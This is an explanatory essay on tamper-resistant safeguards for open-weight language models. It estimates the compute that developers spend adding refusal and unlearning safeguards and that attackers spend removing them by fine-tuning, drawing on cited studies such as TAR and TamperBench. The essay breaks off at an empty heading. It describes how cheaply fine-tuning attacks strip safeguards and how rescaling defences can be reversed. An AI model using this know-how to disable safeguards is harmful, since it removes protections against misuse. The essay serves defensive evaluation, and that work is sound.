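# What Tamper Resistance Costs Defenders and What Undoing It Costs Attackers

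## How to count what each side spends

A tamper-resistant AI model has safeguards that keep working after someone with full access to the model has tried to remove them. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers (usually billions) that determine what text a language model produces from a given input. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for abuse, filter requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off a filter that ships alongside the weights, and that nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads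 a month when they wrote.

After release, only the protections that the developer trained into the weights remain. A safeguard, in this sense, is a trained property that keeps the model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards make the model refuse dangerous requests it could have answered, while others leave it without the knowledge to answer them.

Developers add safeguards by training, and attackers remove them the same way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one training step, a computer runs a batch of text sequences through the model, measures its error in predicting each next token (the loss), works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes. Pretraining starts with random parameters and repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning repeats it on an already trained model with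 a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and developers commonly teach refusal at this stage. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can also fine-tune it, using examples of the behaviour the developer suppressed. No part of the file is locked, so the attacker can change any parameter that the developer changed.

Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguard fails. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them onerous. They add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

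### The attacker's bill as a yardstick

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed judging such defences by what they cost the attacker. They did not claim that a defence could rule out misuse. Their aim was to make harmful adaptation of a released model so expensive, in compute, data and talent, that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". For compute they wrote the aim down as a difference. Fix a level of performance p on the harmful task. Then compare the compute needed to reach p from random parameters with the compute needed to reach p from the released model:

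$$\text{saving}(p) = C_{\text{scratch}}(p) - C_{\text{released}}(p)$$

The saving is what the download is worth to the attacker, and an ideal defence brings it to zero.

Henderson and colleagues did not test this compute measure. Their experiment dealt with how much data an adversary needs, and it used BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They tried to stop the model from learning to infer a person's gender from a professional biography with neutral pronouns, while keeping its ability to identify the profession. After 50,000 steps of defensive training, a simulated adversary got 50 attempts at finding good fine-tuning settings and did about as well as it would have with a randomly initialised model. The result is clean, but it comes from a small classification task and is weak evidence about modern chat models. The researchers themselves warned that the method does not completely prevent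 manipulation for every harmful task, and they expected adversaries to overcome some techniques.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) measures an attacker's compute against the compute used for pretraining, a comparison that has outlasted the paper's defense method. It assumes the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because someone with that much could train a model without safeguards.

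The comparison uses three quantities, all measured in compute. Training compute, T, is the amount needed to train the whole model from scratch. The defender's added compute, D, is the extra amount used to produce the model with the safeguard rather than without it. Recovery compute, A, is the amount an attacker needs to restore the suppressed ability to a stated level, and it is the second term in Henderson and colleagues' formula. The defender-to-attacker ratio, D/A, is above 1 when the defender has used more compute on the safeguard than the attacker needs to undo it. The recovery share, A/T, is the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute needed to train the model from scratch.

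A recovery share of 1 is a somewhat harder target than the one Henderson and colleagues set. An attacker who wants a single ability might get it from a smaller model trained on less text. Training that model from scratch would cost less than T, so the downloaded model would stop being the better option before A/T reached 1.

European regulation already compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train it. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies another company's model can take on the legal duties of a provider. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission assumes a change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

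The same guidelines help decide which compute to count. The Commission includes compute that contributes directly to parameter updates and compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model) and compute that helps only through what people learn from it. Under that convention, D covers the run that produced the safeguard but omits the failed prototypes before it. A covers only the successful attack, so it understates the attacker's total compute if earlier attempts failed. Counting all 50 trial runs that Henderson and colleagues allowed would multiply A by 50 if the runs were of equal length.

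### From training steps to FLOP

Each side's compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A standard estimate is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model reads a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Both this paper and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) leave out the calculations that relate tokens to one another across a long passage, which typically make up less than 10% of the total in the models that the GPT-3 paper analyses.

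Papers on safeguards often report steps instead of tokens. The conversion needs the batch size (how many sequences the computer processes in one step) and the sequence length (how many tokens each contains):

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{batch size} \times \text{sequence length}$$

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same conversion, combining batch size and sequence length into "tokens per step".

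The figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token needs adjusting in some cases. A model that only reads text, for example to decide whether a document is dangerous, skips the backward pass and uses about 2. An attacker who freezes most of the weights and trains a small add-on uses roughly 4, because they don't have to compute corrections for the frozen parameters (calculated from the breakdown in the GPT-3 paper, which attributes about half of the backward pass to parameter corrections). In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

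### An invented example

In this example, a developer pretrains a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it to add a safeguard, which an attacker later removes. Every figure in the table is invented, with FLOP calculated at 6 per parameter per token.

| Cost | Steps × batch size × sequence length | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, training from scratch | (total given) | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
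| D, adding the safeguard | 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| A, removing it | 500 × 20 × 1,000 | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

D/A is 10, so the defender spent ten times what the attacker needs. A/T is 0.00001, so the attacker can recover the suppressed ability for 0.001% of the model's cost. The one-third share in the Commission's guidelines is about 33,000 times larger. The defender also spent little, only 0.01% of T, and a developer could afford to spend many times more if that made the model more resistant to tampering.

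A single ratio cannot show whether extra compute spent on defence adds any resistance. Suppose the developer doubles D to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the attacker's compute, A, rises by a tenth, to 6.6 × 10¹⁷. The overall ratio rises from 10 to about 18, but the developer used 100 extra FLOP for each FLOP added to the attack. Had A doubled along with D, the ratio would have stayed at 10, and the developer could have kept adding resistance at that rate up to the limit of its compute budget. Testing for this requires at least two versions of the same defence, built with different amounts of compute and attacked in the same way.

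### Why steps and GPU-hours mislead

In the example, the defender takes twice as many steps as the attacker but uses ten times the compute, because the defender's batches are five times larger. Step counts from different papers don't show such differences in batch size, or differences in model size and sequence length. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their safeguard against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, varying, among other things, the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and whether the attacker updated all the weights or a small set. Two of those attacks could each take 500 steps and use different amounts of compute. A defender's step can require even more compute, since each step of their main defence includes a simulated attack of 64 steps.

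Measuring both sides' compute in FLOP puts it in one unit, but attacks that use the same number of FLOP can still differ in quality, because a badly chosen learning rate can waste any amount of compute.

The other common unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one training chip. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may estimate compute either by tracking hardware or from the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The two methods can give different ratios between defender and attacker, because GPU-hours include time when a chip is idle. Suppose a chip sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The attacker in the invented example then needs about 1.7 GPU-hours and the defender about 17. If the defender's more complicated procedure leaves the chips idle half the time, the defender uses about 33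 GPU-hours, and the ratio is 10 in FLOP but 20 in GPU-hours.

The more elaborate defences may well leave chips idle. Tamirisa and colleagues had to free up GPU memory before each simulated attack by moving part of their training state to ordinary computer memory, and such transfers probably add time without adding any FLOP that the formula would count. GPU-hours are closer to what someone pays, but FLOP are easier to compare between laboratories with different chips and code.

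### What counts as recovery

A is undefined until someone specifies how much of the ability the attacker must recover. For safeguards that withhold knowledge, the usual measure is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues give the total as 4,157 questions and Tamirisa and colleagues as 3,668, so scores from different papers may not be based on the same set.

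The benchmark also supplies material for building safeguards. Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, use a forget set (data on the knowledge to suppress) and a retain set (data on the knowledge to keep). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge indirectly. Li and colleagues removed sensitive questions and kept ones about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, on the theory that a model without the surrounding expertise will also lack the dangerous part. As some evidence for this, two models scored about the same on the public biosecurity questions as on 122 withheld as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because, as Li and colleagues say, the model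 may be unable to combine what it has learned into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. A low score is better evidence of safety, but a model can contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. An attacker who restores a model's WMDP score has restored its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which does not show how much practical help it can give. WMDP is unsuitable for safeguards that work by refusal, so researchers instead measure how often the model complies with harmful requests.

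Scores make it possible to state a recovery level as a share of what the safeguard took away:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{score with safeguard}}{\text{score without safeguard} - \text{score with safeguard}}$$

Suppose the invented model scored 65% before the safeguard and 25% after it, and the attacker's 500 steps bring it back to 65%. Half recovery is then 45%. If the attack passes 45% after 100 steps, A at half recovery is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, D/A is 50 instead of 10, and A/T is 0.0002%. For the same model and attack, a defender who reports the compute needed for full recovery will make the safeguard look five times as hard to undo as one who reports the compute needed for half.

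The last part of a recovery may take more steps than the first. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery time as the first step at which the loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. In its one-parameter toy case, each step shrinks the loss by a constant factor, so every halving takes the same number of steps. It follows that cutting the loss to 1% of its starting value takes about 6.6 times as many steps as cutting it in half, and that the loss never reaches zero. Real models may not follow this pattern, but "full recovery" always means recovery to within some tolerance, and a tight tolerance can account for most of the steps.

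The number of points an attack must regain also depends on the subject tested. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions and 46.4% on the cybersecurity ones. If a safeguard pushes both scores down to chance, half recovery means regaining about 23 points in biology but only 11 in cybersecurity (calculated from these scores). In cybersecurity, a few points of random variation between runs can therefore decide whether an attack counts as successful.

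### Surviving a test and breaking

Papers on defences often report a withstood budget, which is the largest attack tried that the safeguard survived. Only a breaking point, the budget at which an attack succeeded, measures A. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the attacker's progress on their biosecurity safeguard stalled consistently for 500 steps. Results began to vary in five repeats that ran to 1,000 steps and differed only in the order of the training examples. The 500 steps are therefore a withstood budget, and the recovery cost for that attack is more than 500 steps.

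The compute an attacker needs can depend heavily on the attack. Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from a 34-billion-parameter model, then ran an automatic search for prompts that would draw it out. The search failed after 2,500 steps and more than 7 hours on one GPU, while fewer than 50 steps had been enough against the original model. By that test alone, the knowledge looked very hard to recover, but they also state that their method does not prevent relearning in open models, where an attacker can fine-tune the weights instead of searching for prompts.

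Rosati and colleagues distinguish precisely between a guarantee about one specified attack, which is a lower bound on that attack's recovery time, and a guarantee about a family of attacks. A guarantee about a family has to hold for its fastest attack, which may prepare the model before training starts. Their definition counts only training updates, so a guarantee in compute would also have to include the compute used for any such preparation.

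D/A is a bound only when A comes from an attack that succeeded. Suppose the 500-step attack in the invented example had failed. Dividing D by the withstood budget would still give 10, but the true ratio could be higher or lower. The same attack might have succeeded at 5,000 steps, which would make the ratio 1, or a different attack might have needed only 50 steps of the same size, which would make it 100. A breaking point is firmer evidence, because the most efficient attack can need no more compute than the one that succeeded. The ratio calculated from it is therefore a minimum, and any attack that needs less compute will raise it.

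## Inexpensive safeguards added after training

Most published safeguards for open-weight models are added through short fine-tuning runs on a finished model. These runs use a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute, and attackers have removed the safeguards with runs that were about as short or shorter. The methods differ mainly in what the developer trains the model to do when given harmful text.

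In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in which it declines dangerous requests, or on pairs of answers in which the refusal is marked as better. The model keeps the underlying knowledge.

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from the model. RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. Training pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction, and a second loss term penalises any change to them on retain-set text. LLMU targets the model's predictions, raising the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

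Circuit breaking and representation noising (RepNoise) also scramble activations, but on harmful requests. Circuit breaking trains the model until its activations on these requests are orthogonal to the original model's, pointing in an unrelated direction. RepNoise trains the model until these activations look like random noise.

Three further approaches prepare the model for an attacker's fine-tuning. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, so that the model learns to behave the same way when those representations shift. Booster estimates how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would improve the model's harmful answers, and trains the model to reduce that improvement. Self-destructive training, as in SEAM and the related self-degraded defense (SDD), aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with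 a compliant but useless model.

### Unlearning: the bills on both sides

Tamirisa and colleagues ran several of these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare them with their own defence, and their appendix gives enough detail to estimate how much compute the unlearning methods used. They trained RMU for 250 steps and LLMU for 600. They also built two simple methods, each trained for 600 steps. Maximum entropy spreads the model's predictions on forget-set text evenly over all tokens, and minimum posterior lowers the probability of the correct token.

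They then ran the same 26 attacks, each 500 steps long, that they had used on their own defence. The table shows scores on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where the unprotected model scored 70.5%. In the last two columns, recovered share is calculated from the average score after attack, and D/A is the defender's steps divided by the attacker's 500, assuming equal batch sizes and sequence lengths.

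| Method | Defender's steps | Score before attack | Average score after attack | Recovered share | D/A, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 250 | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% | 0.5 |
| LLMU | 600 | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 600 | 33.2% | 65.8% | 87% | 1.2 |
| Minimum posterior | 600 | 50.4% | 66.0% | 78% | 1.2 |

The true ratios are probably much higher, because the attacks ran for 500 steps but likely needed fewer. The averages also include weak attacks, such as ones that trained only on retain-set text. RMU's ratio is the least certain of the four, since Tamirisa and colleagues don't give its batch size.

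The estimate of the breaking point is better for LLMU. Tamirisa and colleagues tracked the attacker's loss step by step, and in under 20 steps it fell into the range that corresponds to recovered WMDP performance. The defender had trained for 600 steps with 64 sequences per step. If the attacker's batches were the same size, as they were in most of the attacks, D/A is above 30.

Converting this to FLOP takes two more assumptions. Tamirisa and colleagues cut at least part of their biology text into pieces of 256 tokens, so suppose that every sequence on both sides had that length. Suppose also that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 8 billion parameters, the arithmetic gives:

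- D: about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of T
- A: under 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about two hundred-millionths of T

On a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the defender needs about 80 minutes and the attacker less than three minutes. If each defensive step read 64 sequences from the forget set and another 64 from the retain set, D doubles and the ratio rises above 60.

These figures leave out the search for good settings. For each method other than RMU, Tamirisa and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate, run length and warm-up (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start). Half the runs lasted 600 steps and half 1,000, for a total of 12,800 steps per method, more than 600 times as many as the attack on LLMU needed. The 600-step runs performed best, but this is a weak test of whether longer training improves tamper resistance, because they chose settings for general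 performance and don't report how well each of the 16 versions resisted attack.

The pattern is the same in the other two WMDP subjects. Attacks raised RMU's average score from 27.5% to 46.0% in chemistry and from 29.5% to 42.2% in cybersecurity. The unprotected model scored 47.8% in chemistry and 46.4% in cybersecurity.

### Safeguards on harmful requests

To test refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues measured how often the model complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts and jailbreaks. Each of their five attacks made ten training passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant follows harmful instructions, or about 170 steps at 32 conversations per step. If the conversations averaged 500 tokens, each attack used around 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (calculated here for an 8-billion-parameter model).

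| Safeguard | Complied before attack | Complied after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 1.4% | 84.8% |

Circuit breaking was by far the best safeguard before the attack but the worst after it. It barely reduced conversational quality, scoring 8.0 out of 10 on a test where the ordinary model scored 8.1. A developer who tested only with prompts would have picked it. The comparison with RepNoise is less exact because RepNoise was applied to an older model, Llama-2-7B.

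D/A cannot be calculated for these three because Tamirisa and colleagues downloaded the finished models and don't report the compute used to train them. Booster's extra compute per step can still be estimated from its design, which requires one gradient (the calculation of how to change the weights) on the safety data, one on harmful data, and one on harmful data after the simulated attack step. That is about three times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning on batches of the same size, so a short run still takes little compute.

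### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for the most effective attack settings against each model, whereas the attacks above used settings that the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers ran 40 trials for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, varying the learning rate, the prompt format and the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024). They scored the models' answers with StrongREJECT, which rates responses to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing).

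An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, an attack could count even if heavy fine-tuning made the model comply with every request but lose most of its knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search maximised harmfulness alone.

All 21 models in the main comparison failed. The most harmful version of each scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released with built-in defences. After malicious fine-tuning, the ordinary model refused roughly one request in ten, and the version with circuit breaking refused about as rarely. Only the version defended with Tamirisa and colleagues' adversarial training refused much more often, and it had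 lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before the attack.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and SDD changed the average score under malicious attack by at most 0.04. T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that targets selected layers, cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attackers still reached 0.70 or more.

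In a smaller check, Hossain and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning an SDD model on 50 or 100 harmful examples damages its general ability, as intended. But the 40-trial search found settings that made the model harmful while keeping the damage within 10%. This result is relevant to self-destructive training in general, because an attacker who can start again from the original download loses only the cost of a failed run when a model self-destructs.

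That cost is small. The longest run in the search had 1,024 steps of 16 sequences, each at most 2,048 tokens long. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a single chip, such a run takes at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. All 40 trials together take at most 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.009% of T for Llama 3 (calculated using the same 15 trillion tokens). At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the longest run costs about $9 and the whole search about $360. Casper and colleagues give a similar estimate of perhaps tens of dollars for attacks lasting thousands of steps.

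Larger models resisted fine-tuning no better in a preliminary test. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version had reached 0.83 in the main comparison. The larger model did not require more examples. Compute per fine-tuning example and compute per pretraining token both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a bigger model gives the defender no better recovery share.

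The 64-example set-up comes from an earlier tampering evaluation, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and co-authors, 2025). When Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best scores rose only from about 0.63 to about 0.7, so most of the effect came from the first 64.

### Does tuning the defence help?

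Hossain and colleagues also tested whether an inexpensive safeguard becomes more resistant when the developer puts more effort into it. They first weakened the attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful, which works out to about 20 harmful examples in a run of 1,024. Then they tried 30 settings of Booster, attacked each resulting model, and kept the most resistant one.

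The tuned version of the defence helped against the weak attack, but much more on Qwen3-8B than on Llama-3-8B. Compared with no defence, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Every version still scored 0.82 or more after the full-strength attack.

The maximum compute was probably similar for defender and attacker. The largest Booster run in the search made two passes over 10,000 safety examples of up to 512 tokens each. With three gradients per step and most weights frozen, that took about 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ for the longest full-strength attack of the same kind. Both figures are calculated at 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The best settings on either side may have used much less compute than these maximums, so the actual D/A could be well above or below 1.

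Thirty attempts at the defence therefore made one narrow attack harder but did not make a slightly stronger one any harder. An attacker who has the weights has no reason to limit harmful examples to 2% of the training data. A customer of a company's fine-tuning service does, because they have to hide those examples from the company, and several of these defences came out of research on that problem.

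### Why developers and outside testers disagree

Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, while the best result outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. They say ordinary fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards fail within dozens of steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Training on 10,000 examples takes about 156 steps at 64 examples per step, or 625 steps at 16 per step. A developer who reports resistance to 10,000 examples and a tester who finds resistance to several hundred steps may therefore be describing the same amount of training.

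The remaining disagreement is real and comes mostly from the choice of attack. Before running their full search, Hossain and colleagues checked that their copies of the defences worked under milder conditions. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. With T-Vaccine, the same model gave harmful answers 7% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, compared with 15% in the original paper. The developers' claims hold up for the attacks they tried, but fail when the attacker uses only harmful data and gets 40 attempts at finding good settings.

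If Hossain and colleagues' version of a defence fails, that does not always mean the published method fails. They changed some settings, such as SDD's learning rate, when the published ones had little effect. For one of the seven defences, RSN-Tune, they could not find a benefit even with the original code. But a defence that works only with settings nobody else can reproduce is of little use to a developer about to release a model.

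### Slowing the attacker's training

Another inexpensive safeguard leaves the model's answers unchanged but tries to make further training slow. Domenic Rosati and co-authors developed it in two 2026 papers, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. In later work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of research hold under specified assumptions about the attack. These assumptions fix which parameters the attacker trains, the training algorithm, the learning-rate rule, and any random sampling of data, so the guarantees don't cover an attacker who changes any of these.

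The approach works because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a language model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, the model multiplies a "query" number q by a "key" number k. If a developer multiplies every query weight by α and divides every key weight by α, each product stays the same, and so does every output. Training, however, changes. The correction to each factor depends on the size of the other one, so in the original units a single training step with learning rate η makes these changes, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product:

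$$\Delta q = -\frac{\eta}{\alpha^{2}}\,g\,k \qquad\qquad \Delta k = -\eta\,\alpha^{2}\,g\,q$$

With α = 1/24, the query side moves 576 times as far and the key side 1/576 as far. Rosati and colleagues tried this on an unprotected model with 6.9 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Reaching 60% accuracy on the training questions took a median of 225 steps instead of 125. After 293 steps, accuracy on questions held out from training was 42.7%, compared with 60.0% for the original weights. They ran each version only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the slowdown is large.

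Rescaling takes the defender a single pass over the query and key weights, which is fewer than 6.9 billion multiplications. The attacker's extra 100 steps require at least 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP, even at one token per step, which is fewer than any real attack would use. Counting only the compute added on each side, D/A is below 1/600 (arithmetic). No other defence in this group comes close to favouring the defender this strongly.

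The protection lasts only if the attacker trains the weights as released. An attacker who notices the imbalance can reverse it with the same single pass. The attacker then needs only as much extra computation as the defender used, a ratio of 1, and the amount is negligible for both. The equations also assume plain gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues point out that other training algorithms, and attacks that train only some of the weights, need their own analysis.

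Some slowdowns are even easier to undo. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained only a small layer added on top of a frozen model and varied the scale of that layer's inputs. Shrinking the scale to a tenth has exactly the same effect as cutting the learning rate to a hundredth. An attacker can therefore recover the original training run by raising the learning rate a hundredfold, and needs extra compute only to find the right value.

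Their analysis of training speed suggests what a sturdier slowdown would have to change. Under certain conditions on the shape of the loss, the number of steps that is enough to bring the attacker's excess loss down from Δ₀ to δ is roughly

$$\text{steps} \approx \frac{L}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{\Delta_0}{\delta}$$

when the attacker uses the largest learning rate the analysis allows (a simplification of their formula for large L/μ). L measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and it limits the learning rate. μ measures how steep the loss stays while there is still something to learn. Scaling everything down shrinks L and μ together and leaves the ratio alone, which is why a higher learning rate cancels it. A defender has to make L large compared with μ, and in a way that no cheap change of weights can reverse. Even then the formula gives only a number of steps that is enough for the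 attacker, while a guarantee of resistance needs a lower bound.

Rescaling can also speed up an attack, even on an unlearned model that looks well protected. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a small BERT model, and relearning it took an average of 252 steps over three runs, compared with 75 for a model that had never learned it. In one of the three runs, relearning took 280 steps at first, but only 25 after they rescaled the weights without changing any output.

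## Adversarial training against simulated tampering

Booster prepares a model against a single simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues extended this idea in Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer runs a simulated attack of 64 steps, checks how well it worked, and adjusts the model so that the next attack works less well. Because of these simulated attacks, TAR requires about a hundred times as much compute as the unlearning methods it competes with, so it is a good test of whether extra compute increases resistance.

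### How TAR works

The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard that tampering can easily undo. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, which assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its activations on forget-set text with those vectors. Normal training on retain-set text preserves the model's other abilities. On its own, Random Mapping resists tampering no better than RMU or LLMU. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 27.3% on the WMDP biosecurity questions after Random Mapping, but fine-tuning attacks raised the score back to 61.6% on average.

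The second stage is adversarial training, which consists of an inner loop (the simulated attack) inside an outer loop (the updates to the real model). Each pass through the outer loop goes as follows:

1. The developer picks an attack from a prepared set. For biosecurity there were six, made from three choices of training text at two learning rates each.
2. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
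3. At several points along the way, the developer tests the attacked model on forget-set text that the attack did not use, and calculates which changes to its weights would make it do worse.
4. The developer goes back to the weights from before the attack and applies those changes to them, together with a correction that protects performance on retain-set text.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

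$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when attacked models, on average across the set of attacks, still do badly on hazardous text. The second is low when the unattacked model does well on everything else. The two λ values weight the terms.

Step 4 relies on a shortcut. To be exact, the developer would have to work out how a small change in the starting weights alters the weights at the end of the attack, which means differentiating through all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues instead write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + Δ and treat Δ, the total movement during the attack, as if it did not depend on θ:

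$$\nabla_{\theta}\,L_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla_{\theta'}\,L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

This makes the method feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it doesn't account for how different starting weights would change the attacker's path.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained their small model to make the adversary's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, the attacker's loss exploded in the first few inner steps and then came down again, so a patient attacker would have lost very little. They switched to maximising entropy, as in the maximum-entropy method above, but in the attacked model:

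$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy H can't exceed ln(128,256), or about 11.76. At that value every token is equally likely and the output is useless. When training targeted entropy, the defence eventually held at all 64 inner steps. Henderson and colleagues' method, adapted to Llama, resisted attacks less well than TAR and kept less general ability. Attacks raised its biosecurity score to 50.6% on average.

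Tamirisa and colleagues also use less compute by reusing one simulated attack. The safeguard should survive attacks of every length up to 64 steps, and simulating each length separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps per update. Instead, they run one 64-step attack and treat the weights at intermediate points as the results of shorter attacks. They test only some of those points, for example every fourth. The single attack takes about a thirtieth of the steps, but its samples are less varied than those from separate attacks because they all lie on one path.

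### The bill for the biosecurity safeguard

The biosecurity run had 750 outer updates with 64 inner steps each, or 48,000 simulated attack steps on batches of 64 sequences. That is 96 times as many steps as a 500-step test attack at the same batch size, not counting the outer updates themselves.

If the defender tests every fourth point, and each test and retain-set correction uses a batch of 64, the outer loop adds 17 gradients per update. The defender then processes 60,750 batches, about 120 times as many as a 500-step attack. This total excludes the Random Mapping stage, which is probably small by comparison, and the compute used for other testing.

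The figures below are calculated by converting to FLOP under the same assumptions as for LLMU, which are 256 tokens per sequence and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. Longer sequences in both the defense and the attack would raise D and the attack budget without changing their ratio.

| | Batches of 64 | FLOP | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, pretraining Llama-3-8B | | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| D, TAR for biosecurity | 60,750 | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.007% |
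| Standard test attack | 500 | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00005% |

On chips that sustain 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, D comes to about 130 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on the eight A100 chips the team used. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is under $300. The real run probably took longer because of the memory transfers mentioned earlier, but the expense would be negligible for a large developer, which could spend a thousand times as much on TAR and add only about 7% to the cost of the model.

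This more expensive safeguard did far better in its developers' tests than the four cheap unlearning methods. The 26 attacks raised its biosecurity score from 28.1% to an average of 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for the unlearning methods. Its average scores after attack in chemistry and cybersecurity were 27.1% and 28.6%, close to what random guessing would give. However, the 500-step figure is the attack budget it withstood, not the budget needed to undo it, so the ratio of 120 is not yet a D/A.

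### Does a longer simulated attack buy more resistance?

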